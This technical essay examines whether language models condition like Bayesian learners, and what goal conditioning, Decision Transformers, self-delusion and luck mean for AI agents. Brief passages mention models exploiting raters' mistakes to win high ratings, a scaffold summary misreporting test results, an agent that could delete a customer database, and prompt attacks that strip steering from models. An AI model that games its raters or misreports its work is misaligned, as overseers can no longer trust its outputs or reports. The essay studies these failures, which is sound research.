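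Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that such a learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. Given the first $n$ outcomes, its prediction for the next outcome must equal its prediction for any later one:

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

Bayesian predictions about coin flips have the martingale property, which means that imagining an unseen flip adds no information and, on average, leaves the predicted probability of heads unchanged. Suppose a learner begins with all biases of a coin equally likely and sees two heads in three flips. By Bayes' rule, it gives heads a probability of 3/5 on the fourth flip. To predict the fifth flip without seeing the fourth, it averages over the fourth flip's two possible results. The probability of heads becomes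 4/6 if the fourth is heads and 3/6 if it is tails, so the average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before.

The property matters for agents because much of an agent's context is text the model itself wrote. If a model violates the property, its predictions can shift on average as it generates more text, even without new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this introspective hallucination.

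They put data in the prompt, sampled many continuations from each model, and compared these with continuations from a standard Bayesian model. They checked whether the average outcome drifted along the continuation, and whether an outcome was as closely related to a distant later outcome as to the next one. A result outside the Bayesian model's 95% range counted as a violation. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, and GPT-3.5, and ran some of the tests on GPT-4.

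| Data in the prompt | Length of continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin flips | 25 flips | Mostly within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| 50 coin flips | 100 flips | More frequent violations |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve | 50 numbers | Clear violations by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| 80 patients, described in words as having or lacking a symptom and a disease | 40 patients | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models shown |

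They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as the prompt included more coin flips. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the large GPT-3 came closer.

Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian, and that a model which fails the test does not follow "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". I think the second claim goes too far, because a left-to-right model always conditions its own distribution over texts. The failures show that this distribution depends on the order of the data. A learner that expected a biased coin to become fairer with use would also fail the test, even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

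Later work makes the failures look less severe, at least for simple data. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave models a sequence of 100 flips, with a 75% chance of heads in the first half and 25% in the second. The models' predictions closely matched Bayesian updates that gave older flips less weight. With a discount of 0.9 per flip, for example, a flip ten places back has about 35% of the weight of the latest one. Most of the remaining error came from an initial bias towards heads, which all the models had. Discounting can't explain the martingale violations, though, because it leaves the average prediction for later flips unchanged.

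Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact test and measure how much this worsens their predictions. They use log loss, the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions, and mix 1% of a uniform distribution into those predictions before scoring them. With 256 examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 bits more per coin flip than the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the 14-billion-parameter version needed 0.011 bits more. These differences are small, since a fair coin flip takes one bit. However, the models were predicting data supplied from outside. An agent's setting is closer to the experiments of Falck and colleagues, in which models continued from their own samples and violations became more frequent as the continuations grew longer.

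Whether the drift continues may depend on the task. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked tuned models the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, leaving the earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it, and they can be inaccurate. On a set of commonsense questions, accuracy was 50% once the probabilities had settled, compared with 78% when the model answered each question once. Starting the sequence with five independently sampled answers raised accuracy back to 78%.

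*Martingale Score* (2025) extends the idea to longer reasoning. A Bayesian learner's prior belief doesn't predict which way new evidence will move it. If a model that leans towards "yes" tends to lean further towards "yes" after reasoning, the reasoning is partly entrenching its starting view. The score is the slope of a regression of the change in belief on the prior belief, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

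Some of the newest models do well on a related test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for probabilities that should be consistent with each other. In one type of question, a model reads the track record of a news source and estimates the probability that a report is true. In separate calls, it estimates the probability that the source is careful, the probability that the report is true if the source is careful, and the probability that it is true if the source is careless. The direct estimate should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probability of each kind of source. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, had larger errors that persisted when the wording changed. On the hardest questions, which combined several claims and described reliability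 only in words, Haiku's average error was about as large as the difference between 50% and 69%.

The models in Potash's test wrote their estimates after hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. The results therefore show what a trained model can work out, not whether its next-token probabilities match those of a Bayesian learner.

### A stated fact is evidence that someone stated it

Suppose a developer puts the comment "this code is correct" above an empty function and has a base model fill in the function. The prompt conditions the model on the file containing that comment, not on the code being correct.

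The difference can be large. Imagine that 40% of such functions in the training text are correct, and that the comment appears above 5% of the correct ones and 4% of the incorrect ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a function with the comment is correct is

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.05}{0.40 \times 0.05 + 0.60 \times 0.04} \approx 0.45$$

The comment raises the probability of correct code from 40% to 45%, whereas conditioning on correctness would raise it to 100%. The comment helps only to the extent that people write it more often above correct code than above incorrect code. If people mostly wrote it when they were unsure, it would lower the probability.

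The essay *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives a more ambitious account, in which a prompt describes a property of the world and the model samples from the likely worlds that have it. If the prompt introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike, a powerful model would infer how society had changed by then and write the broadcast accordingly. But nearly all texts that open this way are fiction, so a good predictor should probably continue with fiction.

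The essay raises a similar difficulty with RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has published. A prompt could say that a character knows the factors, but this wouldn't supply them. The essay also notes that it is easy for someone to believe such a claim, and the model may then portray a person who is easily fooled.

Gupta and colleagues compared telling models a fact with showing them examples of it. They told models what percentage of the time a coin lands on heads, then measured the probability the models gave to heads. The base models gave roughly 60% to 80% whatever percentage the prompt stated. Tuned versions did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Showing the models actual flips worked much better. Even three flips helped substantially, although 100 flips did not bring the predictions fully into line. A human reader would take the stated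 percentage seriously, so the models probably made poor use of it, more than doubt about its truth would explain.

### Conditions on the whole text

Many conditions that developers care about apply to the whole text, such as that a story never involves violence or that people will rate an answer as friendly. No fixed set of tokens is equivalent to such a condition, because a story can turn violent on its last page however it begins.

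Describing a property in a prompt can come close to conditioning on it when the description and the property nearly always go together. For example, if a prompt says that a chess game follows and gives the first move, a good model will usually continue with legal moves. This works less well for a property like "never involves violence". Suppose 70% of stories contain no violence, and a heading that promises a gentle story raises this to 98%. About 20 out of 1,000 stories will still be violent, while true conditioning would leave none. Discarding the violent stories would close the gap, but a program, not the prompt, does that after the model has written them, and it can take a lot of computation.

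Another objection is that in large models, prompt tuning can match the results of fine-tuning, which suggests that the limit lies in how well people write prompts. However, prompt tuning doesn't search for better words. It adjusts vectors of numbers at the model's input by gradient descent, and these needn't correspond to any tokens. That makes it closer to fine-tuning than to writing a prompt. (Fine-tuning can in principle approximate any condition on texts the model could already produce.)

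To see what true conditioning would require, we can apply Bayes' rule to a single token. Write $x_{<t}$ for the text so far:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) = \frac{P(x_t, c \mid x_{<t})}{P(c \mid x_{<t})} = P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \frac{P(c \mid x_{<t}, x_t)}{P(c \mid x_{<t})}$$

The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary output. The fraction is the chance that the finished text will satisfy $c$ once this token is added, divided by the chance before it was added.

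Suppose that at some point in a story the next word is "knife" with probability 0.1 and "letter" with probability 0.9. After "knife", 30% of continuations are nonviolent, and after "letter", 90% are. The probability of a nonviolent story is therefore 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.84. Conditioning on the story being nonviolent lowers the probability of "knife" from 10% to 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.84, or about 3.6%, before anything violent has happened.

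A simple filter that blocks violent words as they come up would leave the probability of "knife" at 10%, then force every story that used the word to continue peacefully, however unnatural that was. Blocking forbidden tokens one at a time therefore differs from conditioning on their absence.

The hard part is calculating $P(c \mid x_{<t}, x_t)$, which is a sum over every possible way the text could continue. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to write, there are $10^{500}$ continuations. A program can estimate the sum by sampling some of them, but if $c$ is rare, usually none of the samples will satisfy it and the estimate will be zero. Another option is to train a second model to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will satisfy $c$, but the result is only as accurate as those predictions.

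No algorithm is likely to sample quickly from a language model under every easily checked condition. For example, the condition could be that a text opens with the prime factors of a given large number. A program can check this by multiplying the factors, and the model gives the right digits a tiny but nonzero probability. An algorithm that could sample quickly under any such condition would factor large numbers quickly, which no known method for ordinary computers can do.

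### Sampling methods that target a condition

The simplest method is rejection sampling. A program draws complete texts from the model, checks each one, and returns the first that satisfies $c$. This gives an exact sample from $P(x \mid c)$, because discarding the failures doesn't change the relative odds of the successes. The expected number of draws is $1/P(c)$, so a condition that holds for 2% of texts takes 50 draws on average. The number of draws grows quickly with length. If each of 50 moves in a chess game is legal with probability 0.9, about 0.5% of games are legal throughout, and the program needs about 194 draws on average to find one.

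Rejection sampling conditions on passing the check, which can accept wrong code just as the check behind an RLVR reward can.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, a program draws $n$ texts, scores them all and returns the best. With a pass/fail check and random choice among ties, the output is a draw from $P(x \mid c)$, where $c$ is the condition of passing, whenever at least one text passes. If each text passes with probability 0.1, ten draws include a pass 65% of the time, and the program returns a text that failed the other 35%. With a graded score, no single condition describes the output, because the score a text needs to be the best rises as $n$ grows.

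KL divergence gives a way to compare the methods. Exact conditioning multiplies the probability of every surviving text by $1/P(c)$, so its divergence from the original model is $\log(1/P(c))$. For best-of-$n$, researchers commonly used the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved that this formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. For ten draws the bound is about 1.40, compared with 2.30 for exact conditioning on a one-in-ten event. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ approaches exact conditioning on the better output, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely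 that the program will hardly ever draw the same text twice.

Beirami and colleagues also show that a text chosen from $n$ draws beats a single draw at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 80% for four draws, which means that much of the benefit comes from the first few draws.

A variant of best-of-$n$ sampling picks one of the $n$ texts at random, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be picked. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as $n$ grows, the variant's output distribution approaches the original distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward, with a divergence that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Every text keeps some probability, so the method applies a graded preference rather than the strict condition that rejection sampling imposes. The RLHF objective has a solution of the same form.

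All these methods wait until a text is complete before judging it. Sequential Monte Carlo intervenes earlier:

1. The program starts many partial texts, called particles, from the same prompt.
2. The model extends each particle by a token, a sentence or an action.
3. The program gives each particle a weight according to how much its chance of satisfying the condition seems to have changed.
4. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, so that promising ones get copied and poor ones disappear.
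5. It repeats the last three steps until the texts are complete.

In the chess example, a program with 100 partial games would remove about ten after each move for breaking the rules and replace them with copies of legal ones. It would finish with 100 legal games using roughly the compute needed to generate 100 games, while rejection sampling would yield half a legal game on average with the same compute. However, many of the 100 games would share their opening moves, so they wouldn't be independent samples. The result becomes exact only as the number of particles (here, partial games) grows, provided that the final weights reflect the true condition.

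Chess suits the method because a program can detect an illegal move immediately. When the only check is a test at the end of a long programming task, the method has little information for choosing between attempts at earlier steps. It can use a guess about which ones are promising, but a bad guess may remove attempts that would have succeeded. For an agent, copying a particle also means copying its environment. A program can easily copy a folder of files, but it can't copy a live website or a conversation with a customer.

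### A scaffolded run is a chain of conditionals

In the simple loop, the scaffold only adds text to the record, so the model draws every action given a longer version of the same document. Most scaffolds also edit the record, for example by summarising it. If $f$ stands for this editing, the context at the next step is $c_{k+1} = f(c_k, a_k, o_k)$, and the model's part of the run has probability

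$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(a_k \mid c_k)$$

The contexts are now different documents, so this product is generally not the probability the model assigns to any single text. Each call conditions the model on its own prompt, but the run as a whole can't be described as conditioning the model's distribution on any one thing.

*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes such systems as cascades, which are programs with random variables whose values are strings drawn from calls to a language model. These programs can contain loops and calls to tools. A cascade defines a probability distribution over complete runs, and we can condition that distribution even if it isn't the model's own.

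A simple cascade takes a question $Q$, draws a thought $T$, and then draws an answer $A$. Adding a verifier that accepts or rejects the thought, and conditioning on acceptance ($V = 1$), gives

$$p(A \mid Q, V = 1) \propto \sum_T p(T \mid Q)\; p(V = 1 \mid Q, T)\; p(A \mid Q, T)$$

Suppose the model produces a line of reasoning that leads to the answer 12 with probability 0.7, and one that leads to 15 with probability 0.3. If the verifier accepts the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.9, the weights become 0.14 and 0.27, so 15 becomes the more likely answer, at 66%. The verifier applies the condition, so no prompt has to claim that the reasoning is valid, but the condition is only as reliable as the verifier.

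Dohan and colleagues tried a cascade on the game of Twenty Questions, in which one simulated player, Bob, has to guess a concept that another, Alice, can see. Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, wrote both parts. The program discarded conversations in which Bob wrote something other than a question. It also replaced any mention of the secret concept in Alice's replies with the word "concept", so she couldn't give it away. Bob's context could therefore contain sentences the model had not written. With 50 conversations sampled per concept, the system solved 29% of the tasks.

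Editing can also turn an observation into a claim. Suppose an agent runs its tests, and the scaffold later replaces the output with a model-written summary saying that all tests passed. The summary is weaker evidence than the original output if summaries are sometimes wrong. Splitting the work between sub-agents with separate contexts makes their reports independent, so one may recommend deleting a function that the other has just started to use. In a single context, the second report would have depended on the first.

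Conditioning a whole run on success is still well defined, at least when the scaffold can repeat the task from the same starting point. The scaffold can then run the program repeatedly and keep the runs that reach the goal. Dohan and colleagues tested no method beyond this kind of rejection sampling. They regard efficient inference as the core technical challenge and suggest particle methods as a possible approach. For an agent, each sample is a complete run with all its tool calls. These actions are interventions in the world, so a failed run may already have sent e-mails or changed a database.

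## What goes wrong when a model is conditioned on success?

Developers can train a model on runs labelled with their outcomes, instead of running an agent many times and discarding its failures. When they want the agent to act, they supply the label for success. This method is called goal conditioning because the model predicts which actions are likely, given that the agent reaches the goal.

Conditioning a model on success works well in some settings. But it can produce a poor agent even when the model predicts its training data perfectly, because the most common action in successful runs isn't always the one most likely to lead to success.

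### Labelling runs with their outcomes

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to video games and simulated robots. Their model is a transformer that reads a run as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. The return-to-go at a step is the total reward from that step to the end of the run:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

A program can only fill in this number after the run has finished. The model then learns, through ordinary supervised learning, to predict each action from the labels, states and actions before it.

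At run time nobody knows the future rewards, so the user picks a target, such as an expert's score. After each of the model's actions, the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target. If the target is 10 and the first action earns a reward of 3, the next target is 7.

Conditioning on success can produce better behaviour than any single run in the data. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step, and the data contain one walk from A to B to C to the goal and another from D to B to the goal. Neither walk gets from A to the goal in two steps. At B, the first has a return-to-go of −2 and the second has −1. A model conditioned on the best return recorded at each place will go from A to B and then straight to the goal, provided it treats B the same way however it got there. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks and found that it could generate shortest paths.

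*Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* compared its method with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a strong method for reinforcement learning from recorded data. On four Atari games, with 1% of an earlier agent's experience as training data, the results were mixed. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the Decision Transformer scored 268 on Breakout against 211 for CQL, but only 15 on Qbert against 104. Its Breakout score varied a lot between training runs. On nine datasets of simulated robot movement, where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for plain imitation of all the data.

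Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best 10% of the data. This scored 65.9 on a dataset for a hopping robot and 78.8 on a similar one for a walking robot, compared with 67.6 and 74.0 for the Decision Transformer. So conditioning on a high return seems to work much like discarding the bad runs and imitating the rest. Its advantages are that the model still learns from the bad runs how the environment behaves, and that nobody has to test different cutoffs to find the best amount of data to keep.

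Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that only the latest return-to-go matters for the next action, so the model doesn't need the earlier ones. Their version leaves them out and outperformed the original Decision Transformer with less computation.

### Tags in pretraining text

The same method works on ordinary text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a program to score every sentence or line of code in 3.3 billion tokens of training data. They put a tag meaning "good" or "bad" before each one, based on its score, and pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on the tagged data. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" tag. They did this separately for three kinds of unwanted content: offensive language, personal information, and Python code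 that breaks the official style guide.

The tagged model's samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model pretrained on the same text without tags. The tagged model was also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage. Removing the bad documents from the data also reduced unwanted content, but on two of the three tasks it damaged the model's general ability more than any other method tested. With tags, the model can learn from the bad text without imitating it later. In programming, however, the tagged model solved fewer test problems than the ordinary one.

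Introducing the tags early helped. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 when the tags were present throughout training and 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half. The gap widened when they were introduced even later. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they got worse results with it than with supervised fine-tuning and left it out of the comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tags beat well-tuned RLHF.

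The tagged models were harder to provoke with hostile prompts, but ten rounds of searching for such prompts kept finding more effective ones, with no sign of levelling off. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of weakness. An ordinary model has to infer a text's source or tone from the context, much as it infers the writer on the inferred-author account, so anyone who can add text to the context can shift the inference and with it the model's behaviour. A model that receives these properties as a separate input doesn't need to infer them.

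Castillo and colleagues built a model, Mancelle-3B, with such an input. Instead of two tags, it has 844 features that describe the content of the next stretch of text, and the user can mark each one as present or absent. The researchers derived the features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. A separate part of Mancelle-3B reads the features, and the text cannot alter what that part computes. When nobody sets the features, the model predicts them.

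To test Mancelle-3B, they steered it towards a concept and let an attacker add text to the prompt to remove it. When another language model wrote this text, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original concept score. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a conventional model steered by an instruction in its prompt, kept 26%. A fairer comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned to follow such instructions. It kept 85% under the same attack. But an attacker trained with reinforcement learning removed 21 of Pythia-2.8B's 47 steered concepts and only 2 of Mancelle-3B's 37.

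Mancelle-3B did somewhat worse than the fine-tuned Pythia model on most general tests, scoring 35% against 39% on MMLU. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating their training data almost ten times. An attacker who could write directly into the network's internal layers also removed most of the steering. More importantly for agents, the features describe what a text contains, not whether it achieved anything. The experiment shows that training can make a model stick firmly to a condition, but it doesn't test whether sticking to the condition "this run succeeds" leads to good actions.

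### Is a tag better than RLHF?

Some alignment researchers have argued for outcome tags as an alternative to RLHF. They would put human ratings in front of texts, train a model on the tagged texts, and then prompt it with a high rating.

One advantage of conditioning is variety. Suppose that among highly rated story openings, 60% are mysteries, 30% are comedies and 10% are letters. A model conditioned on a high rating would produce the three kinds in roughly those proportions. RLHF with a weak KL penalty tends to remove variation that affects the score, so if the reward model gives mysteries slightly higher scores, the trained model may write almost nothing else. Variety is useful to someone who wants to look through several drafts, especially when it's hard to say in advance what would make one good.

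Another advantage is that the user can ask for a score that is high but not extreme. Suppose 50 answers are rated 9 out of 10, and 2 of them got that rating by misleading the rater. Only 4 answers are rated 10, and 3 of those are misleading. Asking for a 9 then gives a misleading answer 4% of the time, while asking for a 10 gives one 75% of the time. RLHF pushes the model towards the highest score available, so the model is more likely to exploit the raters' mistakes.

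Despite these advantages, a model conditioned on ratings tends to perform worse, because it has to learn the whole range of answers at every rating, which is harder than learning to produce good ones. It will also still exploit raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score rises. Variety matters less when a model acts in the world than when it writes text, since someone who wants a flight booked needs only one booking. Developers may also want to give a model feedback on how it should generalise. This means deliberately moving away from the training distribution, which fits better with RLHF than with faithful prediction.

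The experiments described above don't settle the question of variety. On two tasks, the tagged models tested by Korbak and colleagues produced somewhat less varied text than models with ordinary pretraining, though variety didn't collapse. The tests didn't include an RLHF model for comparison. For agents, the larger difficulty is that predicting what happens in successful runs can give the wrong action.

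### Treating its own actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed what happens when a model that has learned to predict an expert acts in the expert's place. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, illustrate the problem with a stock trader who has private information about whether a share will rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise and sells before every fall, and so always makes a profit. A model learns from records of the trades and profits, but the records leave out the private information.

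The model's predictions about the trader are all correct. It gives "buy" and "sell" a probability of 1/2 each. After seeing the trader buy, it predicts a profit with certainty, because the trader only buys when the price is about to rise.

When the model itself trades, it picks "buy" at random, and this action goes into its context. In the training data, a purchase was always a sign that the price would rise, so the model again predicts a profit with certainty. It would have done the same after choosing "sell", but it actually loses money half of the time. Ortega and colleagues call such errors self-delusions.

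The mistake lies in conditioning on the action when the model should treat it as an intervention. Causal theory writes an intervention as $do(a)$, meaning that something outside the system set the action to $a$, so the action carries no information about what came before it. With $\theta$ for the hidden direction of the price, the two calculations are

$$P(\text{profit} \mid \text{buy}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid \text{buy})\, P(\text{profit} \mid \theta, \text{buy}) = 1$$

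$$P(\text{profit} \mid do(\text{buy})) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, P(\text{profit} \mid \theta, \text{buy}) = \tfrac12$$

The second line differs only in using $P(\theta)$, the chance of a rise before anyone acted. The model can still learn from the results of its action, but not from the fact that it chose the action.

Over many steps, the error can stop an agent from learning at all. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model's data come from an expert who knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 first and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence, the weight on machine 3 being the best is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight on each of the other four is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 3 is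 the best rises from 20% to 33%, even though it just paid nothing. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the factors of 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, and the probability falls to about 8%.

In the simulation, two of the three agents that conditioned on their own actions spent most of their 20 rounds on a wrong machine. All three agents that treated their actions as interventions tried several machines and ended up mostly using the best one. Three runs of each kind are too few to measure how often agents get stuck on a wrong machine, but the calculation explains why it happens.

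This problem differs from the failures of Bayesian updating that Falck and colleagues found in language models. The model in the slot-machine example applies Bayes' rule correctly, but as if an expert were choosing the machines.

Douglas and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen in text. A language model is asked about a research paper, has no information about who wrote it, and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. In its training data, people who named an author had usually seen the title page, so the model continues as though Maxwell were the author. An agent might similarly write, without checking, that a bug is in a certain file and spend the next twenty steps on that file, because programmers who write such a sentence have usually checked.

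The remedy on paper is to replace conditioning with intervention for everything the model itself wrote. However, a network trained only to predict the next token has no way to calculate this, because the answer depends on how the hidden information caused the expert's actions. Ortega and colleagues propose a form of training that builds it in:

1. The agent, which can't see the hidden information, predicts what the expert will do.
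2. It draws an action from its own prediction, and this action goes into its context.
3. The expert, who can see the hidden information, shows what they would have done.
4. Training raises the probability that the agent gave to the expert's action.

Under this scheme, the actions in the agent's context are its own, so they contain no clues about the hidden information, and the agent learns not to infer it from them. But the scheme needs an expert who can respond to whatever the agent does, which recordings can't provide. If the agent buys where the recorded trader sold, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and a different recording that starts with "buy" may come from a day when the price was rising. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, because none of them shows how the expert would respond to the agent's own actions.

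A developer can also let the model act, record what really happens, and train it on the results. In the trader example, half of the model's purchases lose money, and a model trained on those records will predict a profit with probability 1/2. This works only if the training data includes the real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is added to the next training set with nothing to check it against, training will confirm the model's delusions.

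This problem arises only if there is a hidden confounder, an unseen factor that affects both the expert's action and its result. If the records include the trader's private information, that information already gives the direction of the price when the model acts, so conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. The effect is also small when observations soon reveal the hidden factor. This is fairly encouraging for coding agents, which see much the same files and error messages as a programmer would, but less so for tasks where the people who wrote the training text relied on meetings, memories or experiments missing from the text.

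### Predicting weak play later on

A model can also go wrong when nothing about the environment is hidden. Douglas and colleagues show this with a three-round game in which the player chooses diamonds or hearts each round. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins. Choosing hearts first wins with probability 1/2, whatever the player chooses next. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is therefore to choose diamonds every time.

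Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. After starting with diamonds, such a player wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which has probability 1/4. After starting with hearts, the player wins with probability 1/2. Among the winners, the share that started with diamonds is therefore

$$P(\text{diamonds first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

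So the model, conditioned on winning, starts with hearts two times out of three. If it starts with diamonds, it will also play diamonds in the next two rounds, because every winner who started that way did. Its first move therefore reflects how the random players continued rather than how the model itself would continue. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence.

The resulting agent is too cautious. It avoids plans that need several good moves in a row, because most of the people in its data would have failed to complete them. For example, if most rewrites in its training data failed, a coding agent might repeatedly patch a badly designed program even when it could complete a rewrite.

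Retraining the model on its own play fixes this. In the first round, the training data come from a model that starts with diamonds 1/3 of the time and always wins when it does. The share of its wins that started with diamonds is (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. Repeating the calculation gives the following figures.

| Times conditioned on winning | Chance of starting with diamonds | Chance of winning the game |
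|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The agent initially becomes less likely to start with diamonds, the right choice, although it wins more often because its later play has improved. After that, the odds of it starting with diamonds double each time, because starting with diamonds now wins twice as often as starting with hearts.

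Douglas and colleagues prove that this always works under certain assumptions. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the operation that turns a policy into the same policy conditioned on success:

$$\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s) = p_\pi(a \mid s, R = 1)$$

The theorem says that applying $\mathcal{G}$ repeatedly to a starting policy $\pi_0$ produces policies that converge, in KL divergence, to an optimal policy. It assumes that:

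- the numbers of states, actions and steps are finite, and every run starts in the same state;
- the agent sees the full state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action;
- the reward is either 0 or 1, comes at the end, and depends only on the last state and action;
- the starting policy gives every action some probability in every state.

It also treats each round of conditioning as exact, as if the model had unlimited data and learned from it perfectly.

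The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single decision. Each application of $\mathcal{G}$ multiplies the probability of an action by its chance of success and rescales, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, P(R = 1 \mid a)^k$$

If one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the odds of choosing the first over the second grow by a factor of 1.2 with each round of retraining. Odds that start equal reach about 38 to 1 after 20 rounds. For games with several moves, the proof works backwards from the last move. Once the later moves have settled, the chance of success after each earlier move is fixed, and the same argument applies. In the one-decision case, actions with equal chances of success keep their original relative odds, so retraining removes the worse options but leaves the original model's preferences among the best ones.

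### Conditioning on luck

An agent can succeed by luck, and conditioning on success makes lucky events more probable along with good decisions. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, works out the consequences. In this approach, every step of a run has a marker that says whether the step was "optimal", which is true with probability $\exp(r)$ for a reward $r$ of zero or less. The agent's policy is the distribution over actions given that all the markers are true. The value of an action then satisfies

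$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\exp V(s')\right]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. When the environment is deterministic, there is only one possible next state, and the formula reduces to the reward plus the value of that state, as in ordinary planning. When the next state is random, the exponential gives far more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones.

Suppose a safe action leads to a state worth −1, and a risky action leads to a state worth either 0 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of −5. The formula rates the risky action at $\log(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times e^{-10})$, or about −0.69, which is better than −1. If both actions are equally likely beforehand, the conditioned agent takes the risky one 58% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that conditioning changes the transition probabilities along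 with the policy, as if the agent could influence which outcome occurs.

The remedy is to condition only the part of the run that the agent controls. Levine restricts the solution to distributions in which the environment keeps its true probabilities and only the policy can change. The ordinary average then replaces the logarithm of the averaged exponential, so the risky action is worth −5, and the agent takes it about 2% of the time. (The corrected problem is a form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, as RLHF is.)

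Decision Transformers have the same weakness. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling game with three actions in which agents conditioned on their return fail even with unlimited data. The problem also appears in a simpler game with two actions, where one always pays 1 and the other pays 5 half of the time and loses 15 otherwise. Every run in the data that ended with 5 was a gamble, so a model asked for a return of 5 will always gamble, and lose 5 on average. The same model will always take the sure payment if it is asked for a return of 1. The user therefore has to know which returns an agent can reach without luck, and in a complicated environment perhaps nobody knows.

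Retraining on the agent's own runs helps only if success is defined suitably. If any positive return counts as success, the sure payment always succeeds and the gamble succeeds half the time. An agent that first chooses each option equally often then takes the sure payment 2/3 of the time after one round of retraining and 4/5 after two. If success means a return of 5, the agent gambles no matter how many times it retrains. The theorem of Douglas and colleagues holds in both cases because it guarantees only the highest chance of success.

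A pass/fail label also treats all failures alike. A coding agent fails the test whether it leaves a bug unfixed or deletes the customer database. Conditioning on success gives the agent no reason to prefer the first failure to the second, so it can choose a plan with a slightly better chance of passing instead of a much safer one.

### Tests in small games

Douglas and colleagues tested whether retraining removes the first two problems. To test self-delusion, they used a padlock with 15 switches that opens when the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The training data come from experts who know the whole code, so a small transformer can learn the first ten digits but has to guess the rest. In the experts' games, the lock always opens once the last switches are set. A model that has guessed the last five digits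 will therefore predict that the lock is open when it usually isn't.

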